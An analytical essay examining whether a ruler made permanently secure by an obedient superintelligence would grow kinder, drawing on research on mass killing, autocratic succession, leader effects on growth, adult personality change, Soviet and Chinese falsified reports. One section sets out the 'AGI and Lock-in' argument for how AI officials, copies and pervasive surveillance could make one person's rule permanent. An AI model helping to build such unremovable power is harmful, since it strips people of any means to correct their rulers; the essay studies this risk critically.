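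Killers in the Holocaust were often in even less danger from their victims. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a battalion of about 500 mostly middle-aged German reserve policemen who were ordered in July 1942 to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the Polish town of Józefów. Their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward at once, and others dropped out later, but the rest shot around 1,500 people. Browning thinks most of them went along out of conformity, deference and a wish not to look weak. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, thinks hatred of Jews mattered far more.

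Neither motive requires fear of the victims, but these men did not set the policy. The Nazi leaders who set it described Jews, including infants, as a mortal danger to Germany. That danger was imaginary, and real safety can't end a fear that never depended on what the supposed enemy could do.

### Mass killing, ideology and concentrated power

In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues that mass killing is usually a strategy. Leaders turn to it when they care greatly about a goal and think gentler methods have failed. In many cases the goal is to defeat guerrillas, whom an army can't easily find among the civilians who feed them. Valentino traces the largest killings, under Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge, to plans to remake society quickly, which meant taking land and a way of life from millions of people who didn't want to give them up.

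A secure ruler would have no guerrillas to fight but might still have a plan to remake society. Valentino's argument offers some hope, since a ruler with superintelligent help would have more ways to carry out such a plan without killing anyone. But that ruler could also attempt plans that were beyond Mao's power, and might see resistance as a small technical problem.

Barbara Harff tested several causes of mass killing together in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003). She compared 126 cases of severe upheaval since 1955, such as civil wars and collapsing governments, and found that 35 led to genocide or to the mass murder of political opponents. The risk was about two and a half times as high where the rulers held an ideology that excluded some group from their moral concern, and three and a half times as high under autocracies as under democracies. Nearly all modern genocides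 have happened during or soon after upheaval, which suggests that threat matters a great deal. But rulers' beliefs also made a large difference to whether threatened governments committed mass killings. Harff compared only countries already in upheaval, so we can't tell from her figures how often a ruler with such beliefs would kill in calm times.

In *Death by Government* (1994), R. J. Rummel argued that power itself was the main cause, and summed up his finding as "Power kills; absolute Power kills absolutely." He estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, most of them under totalitarian regimes.

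Historians have heavily criticised Rummel's totals. He collected published estimates, good and bad, and derived his totals from their range. His Soviet total was nearly 62 million, far above what most historians have accepted since the archives opened. Tomislav Dulić found in 2004 that Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia relied on unreliable sources and were much too high. The general pattern doesn't depend on these totals, though. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *How Dictatorships Work* that dictatorships have committed nearly 85% of government mass killings since the Berlin Wall fell. Dictatorships rule about 40% of countries, so their rate per country is more than eight times the rate elsewhere.

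But almost every ruler in such data had both great power and much to fear, so the pattern can't show which mattered more. Matthew Krain tried to separate the two in *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997). He found that civil war and other upheavals predicted the start of mass killing better than concentrated power did. This is some of the best evidence for Herd's first premise. It doesn't settle the second, because even the autocrats in Krain's study who faced less upheaval still had to bribe their courts, watch their armies and worry about their neighbours.

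### Whether safer rulers have been kinder

Herd has asked whether monarchs with no real risk of being deposed were kinder than others, and said the answer would help. Nobody seems to have published a study that answers the question.

Ritter (2014), in *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, comes closest to testing this, using data on all modern states from 1990 to 2004. Leaders whose jobs were more secure were less likely to use repression, but when they did, it was more severe. Ritter (2010), in *Conflict Processes and Courts*, suggests that this is because leaders with a strong hold on power are seldom challenged, but groups that do challenge them tend to use extreme methods, and the leaders respond with extreme force.

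Together, the two effects could leave people better or worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a ruler more secure cuts the chance of a crackdown in any year from 40% to 20%, but raises the number of people harmed in the average crackdown from 10,000 to 25,000. The expected number of victims per year then rises from 4,000 to 5,000.

In Ritter's model, rulers repress people to stay in office and to get their way on policy. A ruler whom nobody could remove or obstruct would have neither reason to do so. But all the leaders in the data could still lose power, and the model leaves out cruelty that serves no political purpose.

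European history offers a rougher comparison, because Eisner found that the murder of monarchs became rare after the sixteenth century. Some of these safer kings became gentler in some ways, but Frederick the Great of Prussia and Louis XIV of France did serious harm for reasons other than fear for their thrones. Frederick restricted judicial torture within days of taking the throne in 1740, but six months later he invaded Silesia, beginning a long war. He admitted in a letter that he wanted glory and liked the thought of seeing his name in the newspapers. Louis was at the height of his power in 1685 when he outlawed Protestantism, although French Protestants had been loyal for half a century. He had soldiers live in their homes and bully them into converting, and about 200,000 people fled the country.

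Even a careful study of many monarchs would also struggle to separate the effects of safety from those of constraint. Eisner suggests that kings became safer partly because law increasingly governed how power changed hands. Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney (2013) found that medieval rulers in western Europe came to stay in power longer than those in the Islamic world, and linked this to institutions that made European kings share power with their nobles. If so, the safest monarchs were also some of the most constrained, and their kindness would be weak evidence of how a ruler would behave if he were safe because nobody could constrain him.

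### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It could have threatened to destroy Soviet cities unless Stalin gave up his own nuclear programme, and some Americans wanted a similar policy. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, argued in 1946 that a truly realistic country would destroy an unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. President Harry Truman neither made such a threat nor attacked, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

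The monopoly gave Truman less power than it seems to. The United States had only 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. They were unassembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. A military committee estimated in 1949 that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people without forcing a surrender. Meanwhile, the Red Army could have overrun much of western Europe. So for most of the period, Truman held back partly because an attack might well have failed.

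American institutions also made a war of conquest difficult. Voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years. Congress put the atomic bombs under a civilian commission, and Truman had to face an election in 1948. A ruler with obedient machines would not need soldiers' consent or have to face an election.

That leaves moral reluctance, which Herd's argument requires. Truman seems to have felt it. After the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that no more bombs be dropped without his approval and told his cabinet that he couldn't bear to wipe out another 100,000 people. In 1948 he told advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon and was for killing "women and children and unarmed people". By late 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, but Truman still didn't use them when Chinese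 troops drove his army back in Korea. The small stockpile therefore can't explain all of his restraint, although he also feared a wider war.

But Truman had already allowed the destruction of two cities when Japan could not retaliate in kind. He had reasons that seemed good to him, chiefly to end a terrible war. The example suggests that a fairly decent person with an unmatched weapon may hesitate to use it, but may still use it when the goal seems important enough.

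### Several overlords at once

The argument that rulers are cruel because they feel threatened is not reassuring if several people each control an obedient superintelligence. Each would have rivals who could kill them, and so would have the same reasons for violence as a medieval king. cousin_it expects those who care least about ordinary people to win, although modest generosity would put the others behind only slowly.

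Kindness could also weaken a ruler more directly, because a rival can threaten the subjects she loves. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other by aiming missiles at each other's cities, which worked only because each government minded losing its own. A ruler who didn't care about his subjects could ignore such a threat while making the same threat against others.

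How much this matters depends on how large an advantage callousness gives. Suppose eight overlords fight in pairs until one is left, and each is equally likely to be callous or caring. If a callous overlord beats a caring one 60% of the time, the chance that the final winner is callous rises from 50% to about 65%. If he wins 80% of the time, it rises to about 89%. A caring overlord could still win even when callousness is a strong advantage, but this would be a poor way to choose a permanent ruler.

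Herd agrees that such a contest would be dangerous and would favour the vicious, which is a large part of the case for having only one ruler from the beginning. But a single ruler might first have to win one. Herd's secure and happy ruler could then be someone who had spent years ordering killings and had reached safety partly by not minding them.

Overlords might avoid fighting each other by making treaties and using AI to check that everyone kept them. An overlord known for sparing defeated rivals could also win with less fighting, because rivals who expected mercy would surrender sooner. That would give overlords a reason to spare each other, but ordinary people would have no armies to surrender in exchange for mercy.

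## Death, succession and how far ahead a ruler looks

Death has limited tyranny in two ways. It ends the reign of even a ruler who has defeated or outbargained every rival, and gives somebody else the chance to reverse what he did. The prospect of death also weakens his hold while he is alive, because the people he depends on expect to outlive him and plan for what comes next.

Elizabeth I of England refused to name an heir, partly because she expected plotters to gather around one. In the last two years of her reign, her chief minister, Robert Cecil, wrote secretly to James VI of Scotland to secure a place under him. James succeeded her in 1603. An official in Cecil's position has a self-interested reason to avoid doing anything the next ruler might punish.

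Most modern autocrats avoid naming a successor, who could build up a following and take over early (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022, *After Putin*). In 2019, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan gave the presidency to a man he had chosen but kept control of the security council. In January 2022, the new president took advantage of mass protests to force Nazarbayev out and arrest his allies. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him. Needing an heir therefore makes rulers less secure, which may restrain them or frighten them into a purge.

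### After Stalin and Mao

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Within weeks his successors freed the Kremlin doctors and announced an amnesty that released about 1.2 million prisoners, mostly ordinary offenders. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's purges to a party congress, and the following year the government let the surviving Chechens and Ingush go home.

The new leaders were not obviously kinder than Stalin, and several, including Khrushchev, had helped carry out the Terror. But they had all been afraid of Stalin, and at first none could dominate the others. They had the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, shot in December 1953. After that, leaders who lost power struggles usually kept their lives, and Khrushchev retired on a pension when his colleagues removed him in 1964. Stalin's death helped partly because his successors were insecure, but an heir to an army of obedient machines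 would have no colleagues to fear.

Mao died in September 1976. His chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had Mao's widow and three of her allies arrested within a month, but promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided. By the end of 1978 Hua had lost control to Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, and within a few years peasant families were farming their own plots again. But the Communist Party stayed in power and introduced the one-child policy, under which officials forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised.

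### Regimes that outlive their rulers

Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When autocrats left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, those rates were 43% and 32%. The people around a dying ruler have usually chosen to support him, and they risk losing their privileges if they fight over the succession.

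A "regime" here means the group in power and its rules for governing. By this definition, the Soviet regime survived Stalin's death and the Chinese regime survived Mao's, so the same group can stay in power and govern much less harshly.

Much less changed in North Korea. Kim Il Sung spent years preparing his son to succeed him. The son took over when Kim died in 1994, and a grandson was in power by the end of 2011. At least several hundred thousand people died in a famine in the 1990s, and the state still runs political prison camps. Private markets did spread, but mainly because the ration system had collapsed. A family dynasty partly solves the problem of naming an heir, because a son's claim to rule depends on his father's reputation. Kim's son would have undermined his own claim if he had denounced his father as Khrushchev denounced Stalin.

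In a more recent case, American and Israeli airstrikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. His son Mojtaba took over a week later. In July, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported that his whereabouts were still a mystery. According to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, his written messages repeat his father's confrontational ideology. In August, *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) cited former intelligence officials who thought the Revolutionary Guards might now be making the main decisions. If so, real power may have moved without a visible change in ideology.

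### How much one ruler matters

A ruler's effect on the economy is hard to measure because the economy often affects whether the ruler stays in office, for example when a recession encourages a coup or voters reward a leader for a boom. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to growth. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000 and compared average growth in the five years before each death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

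Growth varies from year to year anyway, so they tested whether it changed more than usual:

*J* = average of [(growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2*σ*²/*T*)]

Here *σ*² is the normal variance of a country's annual growth and *T* is five years. The term 2*σ*²/*T* is the squared difference that chance alone would produce, so *J* should be about 1 if leaders don't matter. It was 1.31. The effect of having a leader one standard deviation better than average is then

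√((*J* − 1)*σ*²/*T*)

With *σ* at 6 percentage points, this comes to about 1.5 points of growth a year. Over twenty years, that would make a country about a third richer.

Among autocrats *J* was 1.62 and the effect was 2.1 points a year, while the deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference. The likely reason is that parliaments, courts and rival parties stop an elected leader from doing great harm or great good. The effect was strongest among autocrats with no parties or legislature, which supports this explanation. But democracies also choose leaders differently and remove bad ones more easily, and 57 deaths are too few to separate these causes.

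On average, growth hardly changed after the 57 deaths, and the slight rise after autocrats died could easily be chance. Death can remove a good ruler as well as a terrible one. In some countries, though, growth rose sharply. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year from his death to 2000. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4% a year from then until 2000.

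Jones and Olken also looked for the decline that Acton's maxim suggests. If rulers got steadily worse in office, growth should have recovered most after the longest reigns, but neither a leader's age nor their years in power predicted the change in growth. Growth is a poor measure of cruelty, since Soviet industry grew quickly under Stalin. It is also hard to attribute to any one leader. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant.

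Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, used luck in a similar way to study how assassination affects political institutions. They collected data on 298 attempts on national leaders since 1875, of which 59 succeeded, and focused on those in which the gun fired or the bomb went off, because whether the leader then dies is largely chance. The Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, for example, survived an attempt in 1976 because the grenade bounced off his chest.

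A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin killed its autocrat than after a failed attempt. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow the country's rules. The deaths of democratic leaders had no such effect. But failed attempts seem to make democracy slightly less likely, and about three-quarters of attempts fail, so on average an attempt changes little.

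These results seem to conflict with the finding that regimes usually survive a ruler's natural death, partly because the studies make different comparisons. Jones and Olken compare murdered autocrats with autocrats who survived an attack, while the figures on natural deaths compare those deaths with exits such as coups and revolts, which often bring down the whole regime. Autocrats who die naturally have also ruled for 16 years on average, long enough to surround themselves with people who want the system to continue.

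### Rulers who expect to last

Death can also make a ruler worse. Olson's warlord took only 40 sacks a year from a harvest of 120 because he expected to collect again. Suppose he could instead seize all 120 once, after which the farmers would flee. If *p* is his chance of keeping power from each year to the next, his choices are worth

Plunder: 120

Restraint: 40 + 40*p* + 40*p*² + … = 40/(1 − *p*)

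The ruler gains more from restraint than from plunder if *p* is more than two-thirds, which means he expects to rule for more than three years, counting this one. Restraint is worth 80 sacks at *p* = 0.5, so he plunders, but 400 at *p* = 0.9, so he holds back. Olson thought hereditary succession encouraged restraint, because a king who wants to leave his son a rich country cares about harvests he won't live to see.

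By this reasoning, an immortal ruler should be the most restrained of all, but only if he is patient. If he values a sack next year at 60% of a sack today, restraint is worth only 100 sacks to him even if his reign is certain to last forever, so he plunders. The argument also protects only people whose work he needs, which excludes anyone he can replace with machines, since machines don't run away.

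A very long horizon could even make a ruler harsher. A 1-in-10,000 chance each year of being overthrown hardly matters to a ruler with ten years to live. Over 10,000 years it adds up to a 63% chance, so an immortal ruler might suppress dissent that a mortal one would ignore.

The evidence on long reigns is not encouraging either. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. Each extra year a ruler had been in office was associated with annual growth about 0.13 percentage points lower, or 2.6 points lower after twenty years. The effect appeared mainly in young states, which have fewer established institutions to constrain a ruler. A ruler's time in office didn't seem to matter much in oil-producing countries.

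An earlier version of *The dictator effect* (2014) suggests that an ageing dictator starts to plunder again because he has less future to protect. He also gets worse information, because people are afraid to bring him bad news. The published version emphasises bad information and changes in the dictator's personality. It matters which explanation is right, because immortality would keep a ruler's future from shrinking and an honest AI could tell him the truth, but neither would necessarily stop power from changing his character.

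Papaioannou and van Zanden's finding is also hard to reconcile with Jones and Olken's. If long reigns steadily held growth back, growth should have recovered after long-serving rulers died. Jones and Olken cite other work in which autocrats protected property and contracts better the longer they held office. Perhaps long rule does most damage in the young states that Papaioannou and van Zanden studied.

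Good economic results don't prove that a ruler cares about people. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (Millemaci, 2025) finds less long-term benevolence under autocracy than under democracy, and attributes the rapid growth of some autocracies mainly to their rulers' self-interest.

### How technology could remove the limit

The researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that a cure for ageing would, by itself, keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because most dictators lose power in other ways first. It would matter more for the most entrenched dictators. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied dictators who left office after the Cold War, and found that death ended 40% of the reigns of those who had concentrated power in their own hands and ruled for at least twenty years.

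A ruler's expected time in power depends on both his risk of being overthrown and his risk of dying. Suppose that each year he has a 10% chance of being overthrown and a 3% chance of dying. He can expect about 8 more years in power. A cure for ageing raises this to 10 years, complete protection from overthrow raises it to 33, and with both he could rule indefinitely.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI could provide both. They list foreign intervention, ageing and death, internal rebellion, and new technologies that favour new values as the reasons why past states did not last. They then consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Their argument has three parts:

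1. *Preserving the aims.* A ruler's wishes could survive in a digital copy of his brain, or in an AI that had questioned him about thousands of hard cases. Computers could keep many copies and correct errors by majority vote. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of an error, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%.
2. *Carrying them out.* AI workers could replace officials who have ambitions of their own. If the workers' values might have drifted, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it the facts and ask it to decide. At the extreme, the institution could forbid any line of thought that might change its values.
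3. *Preventing disruption.* An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building dangerous weapons or a rival power.

This would remove both limits that death imposes on a ruler. His aims could outlast his body, and his AI officials would have no careers to protect under the next ruler.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third parts solid. They are less sure of the second, because they can't rule out every way an AI's values might drift. They are especially confident that such a system could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could halt all progress. They think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, leaving aside interference from aliens. These are claims about what is possible, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want a system they couldn't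 later change.

Herd similarly argues that a secure ruler is unlikely to commit to a fixed future because that would mean giving up freedom. But a ruler could stay free to change his own mind while preventing anyone else from changing anything. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that lock-in could happen gradually. A ruler who only wanted to be safe for a few decades might build most of the necessary surveillance, and then be able to extend it for centuries at little extra expense.

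Others disagree about how durable such systems would be. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that complex software tends to become rigid and fragile with age, as organisations do. Restoring an old copy would avoid some of this, but the copy would have to learn everything that had happened since. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), takes the possibility of lock-in seriously and treats immortality as one route to it, because old values have always faded as one generation replaced another.

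### More time, but no successor

An immortal ruler who was cruel or foolish would have more time to change for the better, and might do so after two hundred years. The subjects of a kind immortal ruler would never have to worry about the heir.

More time also means more chances to make a mistake that nobody can reverse. A commenter on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* suggested that a ruler might ask the AI for some strange change to his own mind before he ever thought of asking for moral improvement, and never think of it afterwards. Suppose that each year he has a chance *g* of settling permanently on a good course and a chance *b* of settling permanently on a bad one. If both chances are small, the probability that the good choice comes first is close to

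*g*/(*g* + *b*)

If *g* is 1% and *b* is 2%, this is about one in three, and living for another million years doesn't improve it.

A mortal ruler might die before making either choice, and his successor could start again. Neither Stalin nor Mao had a change of heart and undid his worst policies. Other people undid some of them, and most Soviet and Chinese citizens only had to outlive one man to see it happen. The subjects of an immortal ruler couldn't wait for his death, so they would have to persuade him to change his policies.

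## Whether a secure ruler would improve or drift

Persuading an immortal ruler to change might take little effort if Herd is right that he would grow kinder by himself. Herd thinks that the fight for power corrupts people, whereas secure power "purifies" them. The argument has four steps:

1. Circumstances shape how people behave and, over the years, what sort of people they become. Threats and rivalry make them worse.
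2. Secure power with an honest, highly capable AI adviser is the safest circumstance there is. The ruler has no enemies to fear, little to gain by hurting anyone and no false reports to mislead him.
3. People rarely bind themselves against changing their minds, because that would mean giving up freedom. The ruler would therefore go on reflecting for decades or centuries.
4. Most people start with more goodwill than ill will, so all this reflection would make most rulers kinder.

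Herd uses "purify" to mean that the ruler's beliefs and values would become more consistent. Herd accepts that this would make a mostly malicious person worse, but it could also make a fairly decent person worse. For example, many believers think that unbelievers will go to hell but still leave them in peace. A ruler who acted consistently on that belief might start forcing people to convert.

### Whether safety improves character

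Pressure changes behaviour. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. The experimenters chose at random which students to hurry, so differences in character probably don't explain the gap.

Herd's first step also requires circumstances to change character, and there is some evidence that they can. In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee in North Carolina opened a casino and began paying each adult member about $4,000 a year from the profits. Randall Akee and three colleagues found in 2018 that children in these families became more agreeable and conscientious than similar children whose families received nothing. Parents in these families also got on better with their children. This is good evidence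 that relief from hardship can improve people, although these were children, and the payments lifted many of them out of poverty.

Adults who become richer may shift their idea of fairness in a direction that suits them. In a 2014 study of British lottery winners, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald found that winning made people more likely to support the Conservatives and to think that ordinary people already got a fair share of the nation's wealth. A ruler who owned everything would have a stronger motive than a lottery winner to believe that he deserved what he had.

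### How much adults change

Herd thinks people change far more over a lifetime than most of us assume. In a 2006 review of 92 samples, Brent Roberts, Kate Walton and Wolfgang Viechtbauer found that people become more conscientious and emotionally stable, mostly between the ages of 20 and 40. Agreeableness rose only in old age, when openness to new experience was falling. So the average person matures, but a ruler who took power at 55 would already have done much of that maturing.

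The usual explanation for this maturing is also a problem for Herd's argument. Roberts and others think young adults become more responsible because they take on jobs, partners and children, and other people then expect things of them, but nobody could hold an absolute ruler to such expectations.

Moral and political opinions seem even more settled. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) examined Americans' answers to 183 survey questions over several years. On most questions, adults' answers fluctuated but showed little lasting change. Attitudes to gay rights were among the exceptions, and they changed during a long public debate.

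None of these researchers followed anyone for 300 years, and Herd doubts that people could keep up a grudge for centuries. Very small changes could add up over that time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler's goodwill starts at 0.5, and that below zero he wishes people ill. Each decade adds a steady push *m* and a random shift with a standard deviation of *s*. After *n* decades,

average goodwill = 0.5 + *nm*

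standard deviation = *s*√*n*

Suppose *s* is 0.1 and *n* is 100, or a thousand years. If *m* is 0.02, the ruler's average goodwill rises to 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and he is about 98% likely to be kinder than when he started. If *m* is −0.02, he is about 93% likely to wish people ill, compared with about 31% if there is no steady push. Over a long reign, the direction of a slight pressure matters more than the ruler's initial goodwill, so choosing a good ruler might not protect people for long.

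Herd's third step is that the ruler would leave himself free to keep changing. But people quite often bind themselves, for example with marriage or religious vows, and they may not feel that they are losing anything. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people how much they had changed in the past ten years or expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered changing more than they expected to change, which the researchers called the "end of history illusion". Faulty memory may explain some of this gap, but a ruler with the same illusion could make his present values permanent and think he was giving up very little.

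### What keeps people decent

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) gives an account of corruption that would apply even to a ruler with nothing to fear. The title refers to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power. Wise characters refuse it because of what it might do to them.

By this account, most people want some things that are good for others and some that aren't. Other people reward the first kind of desire and punish the second. Faking decency all the time is tiring, and friends and colleagues often see through it, so becoming fairly decent is usually easier. A ruler with absolute power no longer receives these rewards and punishments. The people around him also hide their complaints, so he may not know that he has changed, and his worse desires can grow.

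Cotton-Barratt developed this idea partly by questioning language models about existing theories, so it is a hypothesis, not an experimental finding. It is consistent with how young adults mature and with hints from laboratory studies that powerful people are kinder when others can see them. In Herd's favour, Cotton-Barratt concedes that someone with absolute power would at least have stopped doing unethical things to get it.

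Herd expects criticism to keep reaching the ruler. People would call him a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, and he would almost certainly ask his AI whether they had a point. He could tell the AI to be gentler, but Herd thinks he would remember giving that order, whereas people who deceive themselves in the ordinary way don't notice doing it. That difference is real but may be small. People who unfollow everyone they disagree with also know they did it, and within a year most of them probably think they are seeing a normal range of opinion.

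More seriously, the ruler could ignore criticism without consequences. A man whose wife says he has become a bully can't easily ignore her, because she may leave. An absolute ruler could replace her or forbid her to go. In a footnote to *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd admits that leaders tend to collect flatterers, persist with bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful subjects, and that this could lead them to order their AI to flatter them too. Herd expects this to matter mainly in the short term.

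A reader of the debate pointed out that many people today are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. A safe ruler might therefore try to control culture so that people admired him. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but replied that the easiest way to win good opinions is to give people what they want. Herd added that the ruler could also have his AI make everyone think highly of him, and that this needn't be very harmful in itself. But if Cotton-Barratt is right, doing so would remove the last outside influence on the ruler's character, because nobody would disapprove of anything he did.

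### The ruler as a three-year-old

Another commenter thought that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something has gone wrong that they can't avoid facing. Even then, they usually try entertainment and shopping first, and start the hard work only when those stop helping. A superintelligent AI could supply distractions that never stopped helping. The ruler could ask it to make him wiser with as little hardship as possible, but the commenter doubted that most people would think to.

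The commenter illustrated the point by imagining a three-year-old ruler whose every wish the AI grants. The child faces difficulties only if they ask for them, and their brain matures only if they ask for that too. Such a child seems unlikely to become a good adult, or to grow up at all.

Puyi became emperor of China in 1908, two months before his third birthday. He lost the throne in 1912 but kept his court in the Forbidden City until 1924. He wrote in his memoirs that he routinely had eunuchs flogged. He once planned to reward a puppeteer with a cake full of iron filings, to see what the man would look like when he bit it, but his wet nurse talked him into using dried beans instead. By his account she was the only person who could restrain him, and the court sent her away when he was eight. His case is some evidence against the view that getting your own way makes you kinder, though he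 wrote the book after years of Communist re-education and so had reason to make his early life sound bad.

The comparison with the child is exaggerated, because an adult ruler would start with habits and memories that the child lacks. It applies better to whatever the adult hasn't learned yet, since he can't ask for an experience he doesn't know he needs. He might also ask early on for a foolish change to his own mind that would stop him from ever wanting to improve.

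The same commenter suspected Herd of assuming that other people's minds work like Herd's own. Herd expects most people who reflect for long enough to settle on roughly "libertarian utilitarianism", which means leaving others free and making them as happy as possible while keeping plenty for oneself. Herd also finds it hard to believe that anyone would choose a dull future and never change their mind. The commenter compared this to a Christian who can't imagine anyone living without God and never trying to worship him.

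Herd replied that nobody's values need to change, because even slight goodwill is enough for a ruler to order his AI to make people's lives better. This answers the point about complacency well, because a lazy ruler could give that order in his first week and never bother to cancel it. But Herd has abandoned the claim that secure power improves people and relies instead on the claim that generosity requires little of a ruler. The argument also works only if the ruler's goodwill lasts, or if he stays too lazy to interfere when it fades.

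### The Ryazan meat fraud

Herd argues that ignorance and incompetence caused more deaths under dictators than malice did. If so, a ruler with better information could do much less harm without becoming any kinder. One of Herd's examples is the "Ryazan miracle", in which a Soviet party boss promised Nikita Khrushchev he would triple his region's meat production.

*Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki 2013) uses party archives to reconstruct what happened. In December 1958 the region's party conference pledged 75,000 tons of meat for the following year, about one and a half times the plan. The regional boss, Aleksei Larionov, telephoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later one of Khrushchev's most trusted officials arrived and asked for 150,000 tons, apparently on Khrushchev's behalf. So the impossible promise came at least partly from the national leadership.

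A year later Larionov announced that the region had delivered all 150,000 tons. It had produced about 60,000. Officials had bought another 39,500 tons elsewhere, some of it from shops in Moscow. They recorded 31,200 tons of cattle as delivered, though the animals were still on the farms, had already been counted, or did not exist. They faked at least 16,800 tons more by selling meat back to the farms on paper, so that the farms could deliver it again.

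Fear helped keep the deception going. Larionov threatened to throw an accountant out of the window for asking about it. In April 1960 a local procurement official, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev to ask where the meat was. Within five weeks his district boss had held a meeting where 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin, several calling him a drunkard, and had collected more than 60 signatures from people who denied his story. Evtiukhin backed down. Moscow also received a convincing warning about another district, but one of the leaders later said they had believed a letter denying it because so many comrades had signed.

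But Gorlizki thinks fear and ideology can't fully explain the fraud. The boss of Kirov, a similar region, bullied his officials as Larionov did and also wanted to lead the country in meat, yet officials there cheated much less. Larionov had worked with his key district bosses for about a decade and had protected and promoted them, so they trusted one another enough to lie together. The economist Mark Harrison likewise found that accounting fraud in Soviet industry commonly involved a conspiracy.

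Larionov killed himself in September 1960, as Moscow was preparing to dismiss him. By December at least one member of the Soviet leadership had openly acknowledged the true figure to colleagues, but the official account still said that Ryazan had delivered 102,000 tons, because that spared Khrushchev some embarrassment. Khrushchev ordered investigations in other regions, and many officials lost their jobs as a result, but having accurate information had not made the leadership honest with the public.

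### The Great Leap Forward

False reports did far more damage in China. In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise rapidly while moving peasants into huge communes. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. By September 1958 officials in Guangdong were claiming a rice yield equal to about 450 tonnes a hectare, far more than any field can produce. All 22 provinces with available figures exaggerated their grain harvest that year. Jilin exaggerated least, overstating its harvest by 13%, while Shandong overstated its harvest by 308%.

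Mao and his colleagues allowed for some exaggeration, but not nearly enough. A vice-premier told Mao that even in the worst case the 1958 harvest would be 375 million tons, but it was about 200 million. The leaders worried about what to do with the surplus they expected, so they cut the area planted with grain by about a tenth in 1959 and exported a record 4.2 million tons. By Fan and colleagues' estimates, about 4 million people died of hunger that year and 10 million the next. Deaths fell to about 2 million in 1961, when the government finally organised relief.

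Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain to find out who knew about the famine. Beijing decided how much each province had to send away, while provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to hungry villages. In 1959, officials were already selling more back where the famine was worse, but Beijing didn't start to spare the worst-hit provinces until 1961. The officials evidently knew about the famine, yet they kept reporting good harvests.

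This doesn't prove that Mao was ignorant, because a ruler who knew and didn't care would have sent the same orders. Fan and colleagues consider that unlikely, because mass death threatened Mao's position and because he reversed most of his policies once the truth came out. He also sent his bodyguards to their home villages to see what was happening. The historian Frank Dikötter, who used provincial archives, thinks Mao knew a good deal and pressed on.

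Mao had also taught people not to tell him bad news. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap and its false statistics at a party meeting in Lushan. A first-person account in Time's *No Dissent* says that Peng and his allies warned of famine, but Fan and colleagues report that his letter to Mao didn't mention one. Mao replied in *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), urging his colleagues to listen to unpleasant words as well as pleasant ones. He then said that he had learned to "listen for one or two weeks and then counter-attack". He also argued that the state would collapse if newspapers printed every mistake that farm brigades made. Peng lost his post, and officials went on reporting good harvests.

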